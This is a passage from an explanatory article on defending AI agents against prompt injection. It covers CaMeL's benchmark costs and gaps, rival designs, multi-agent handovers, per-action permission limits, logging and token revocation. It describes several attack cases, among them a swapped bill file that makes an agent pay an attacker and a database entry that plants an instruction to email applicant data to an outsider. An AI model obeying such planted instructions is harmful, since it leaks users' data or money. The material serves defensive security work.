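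Some attacks also get past the policy. The consultant may already be authorised to read the contract, even though the employee meant to send it to someone else. An employee may also have copied a false address from an email into notes that only staff can edit, so the address is labelled as coming from a trusted author.

### What CaMeL costs and where it fails

Garby reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, three times each, with CaMeL's policies on and off. The attack column covers only the runs that finished.

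| Model | Policies | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 (71%) | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 357 |

The policies reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half and stopped only a few attacks. The size of that reduction is uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks. The benchmark probably also understates the policies' value. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a step that a plan for the user's task would not contain, so the fixed plan should stop it without any policy. Attackers who knew about CaMeL would try to change a recipient or an amount instead of adding a step.

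Some of the lost tasks were also unsafe to begin with. Garby cites the developers of a similar system, who found that many benchmark tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit", such as reading a bill from a file and following its payment instructions. If an attacker replaces the file, the agent pays the attacker, and labels can't distinguish the two bills because both come from the same place. An attack of this kind succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation, though its developers considered it outside the threats CaMeL was meant to stop.

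Garby's own agent, Randori, lets the planning model mark particular untrusted data as acceptable before anyone has read it. Randori completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with policies on. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs, both involving the replaced bill. Letting the model make these exceptions is useful, but it means a model again decides when outside data may control a payment.

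A broad request can also remove the protection of the fixed plan. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. CaMeL's planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents determined which tools ran. With the policies off, an attacker who controlled the file could control the agent.

CaMeL's labels also have gaps. Suppose a program sets a marker to "rich" and changes it only if the customer's balance is low. CaMeL labels the marker as secret when it changes. If the balance is high, the marker keeps its public label even though it reveals that the balance is high. The program could then send an email that depends on the marker. An attacker normally can't write the program, so this flaw seems more damaging to CaMeL's theoretical guarantee than to a company using it. Garby's calculus closes this gap and comes with a machine-checked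 proof.

FIDES is less strict about what the planning model may see. It hides a tool's result only if the result would make the model's context less trusted or more confidential. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft report that, with its policies on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo and completed 8% more tasks than a simple agent with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the policies off, attacks got through and FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the simple agent. Both models are old, but the results suggest that choosing carefully what to hide can recover some of the lost work.

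CaMeL checks each action only when the program reaches it, so a long task may fail at the last step. An extension by Nikolaou and colleagues checks the plan before any tool runs. For example, a security team may require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If some path through the plan disconnects the computer without approval, the extension sends that path to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan. The method sometimes rejects safe plans that contain loops. It also can't check details that become known only while the plan runs, such as the recipient of an email, so CaMeL's own checks are still necessary.

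Planning in advance suits routine office requests better than work in which each result determines the next step, such as investigating an unfamiliar fault. Operating a computer through its screen is especially hard to plan because the plan must cover what might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such work averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for AgentDojo.

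### When one agent instructs another

Several CaMeL agents working together can lose the protection that each has alone. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with three agents running on GPT-5.2. A user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A second agent fetched the applicants' details from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outsider.

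The first two agents treated the database text as data and kept to their plans. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to a third agent, which sent messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added the email. The same weakness affected Sentry's Seer and ServiceNow's agents, which don't separate reading from planning in this way.

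Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents two channels for messages. One carries trusted instructions, and the other carries data that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. The interpreter refuses any instruction that contains text from a tool. They tested five models, with 949 attacks against each:

| Arrangement | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
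| CaMeL with separate channels | 0% |

The averages combine very different results. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5, although the benchmark's attacks did not adapt to the model. The tests also ran without policies, so a false recipient could still have been accepted.

On 112 industrial tasks without attacks, running CaMeL in each agent reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channels reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average. This design may therefore reduce task completion less as models improve, even if the models' own resistance to attacks also improves.

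Few companies can yet buy a system that uses trust labels on data. None of the 21 products that Wang and colleagues examined in April 2026 used them. A company can build a rough version with two agents. One reads outside text and fills in a fixed form. The other can act but receives only the form, whose values may still be false.

### Defences for each class of action

The table applies these defences to the six classes of action. It assumes that the model has already been deceived.

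| Class | Main defence | What it blocks | Work it prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | The user's own access rights at retrieval, narrowed to the task | Other people's files and unrelated records | Broad searches across departments | Anything the task itself opens |
| Edit a record | Write access to particular records and fields | Bulk changes and deletions | Large clean-ups and unforeseen corrections | False values in permitted fields |
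| Communicate outward | Limits on recipients and on every network route | Sending data to an unlisted destination | Writing to new contacts; showing outside images | Leaks through permitted recipients and relays |
| Change permissions or configuration | No such rights for any agent that reads outside text | New administrators and altered DNS | Automatic repairs based on logs or tickets | A person or second agent who acts on a false report |
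| Execute code | An isolated environment without credentials or network access | Theft of keys and downloads of hostile programs | Installing packages and testing live services | Flaws in the isolation; harmful code that someone later runs elsewhere |
| Create or instruct another agent | Separate channels for instructions and data; no more rights than the user has | Outside text becoming an instruction; borrowed authority | Free-form handovers and automatic creation of agents | False data that affects a planned decision |

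The restriction in the fourth row disrupts the least work at most companies, because they change access rights and DNS less often than they answer customers. The third is harder to apply strictly, since many agents are meant to write to people outside the company. The Rule of Two leads to a similar division, but it doesn't show how much of an agent's usefulness a company can keep by narrowing a permission instead of removing it.

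### Logging and revocation

Even with these limits, organizations still need to detect when an agent misuses its permissions. Goel recommends logging every tool call and every decision by the agent. A useful log entry also records the user, the agent, the credential, where any data was sent, and which outside documents were in the agent's context. The log should include refused calls, since a run of refusals may be the first sign of an attack. The agent must not be able to edit the log.

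Many companies can't yet produce such records. LBC's *Sensitive data exposed through workplace AI* reports a September 2026 survey of 400 IT security decision-makers at British and American companies with more than 500 employees. Of these, 62% could identify which users or departments were sending data to AI tools, but only 48% could produce records of the types of data that had left, and 56% said autonomous agents fell outside their existing controls. BlackFog, which sells software to prevent unauthorised data transfers, paid for the survey.

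Logs help only if someone can stop the agent in time. Many applications accept a signed token until it expires, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. Disabling the agent's account prevents it from getting a new token, but the old one keeps working. An agent that makes a call every five seconds could make up to 180 more calls with a token that lasts 15 minutes, and up to 17,280 with one that lasts a day. For the most dangerous tools, the application should check with the issuer on every call, even though this makes each call slower.

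Rate limits reduce the damage an attack can do before anyone responds. If an agent normally sends 20 emails a day, a cap of 50 allows for busy days but stops the agent from emailing the whole customer list. The cap doesn't prevent attacks that need only one email.

### Official guidance and proposals

Most of the official material is advice. NIST, the US standards agency, has long included least privilege in its general catalogue of security controls, which is mandatory for US federal agencies but optional for most private companies. The NCSC's December 2025 post on prompt injection is guidance for British organisations and creates no legal duty.

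Government guidance on agentic AI from several countries, including the US, recommends a gradual approach. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, organisations should start with separate, low-risk tasks and keep their established security controls. Under the guidance, a human remains accountable for what an agent does.

In November 2026, LBC reported that British ministers were preparing proposals for incidents in which organisations can't adequately monitor or control their agents. The proposals could require the organisations covered to monitor agents' actions, notify others affected by an incident and preserve evidence of what went wrong. They still need consultation and parliamentary approval, so they impose no duties yet.
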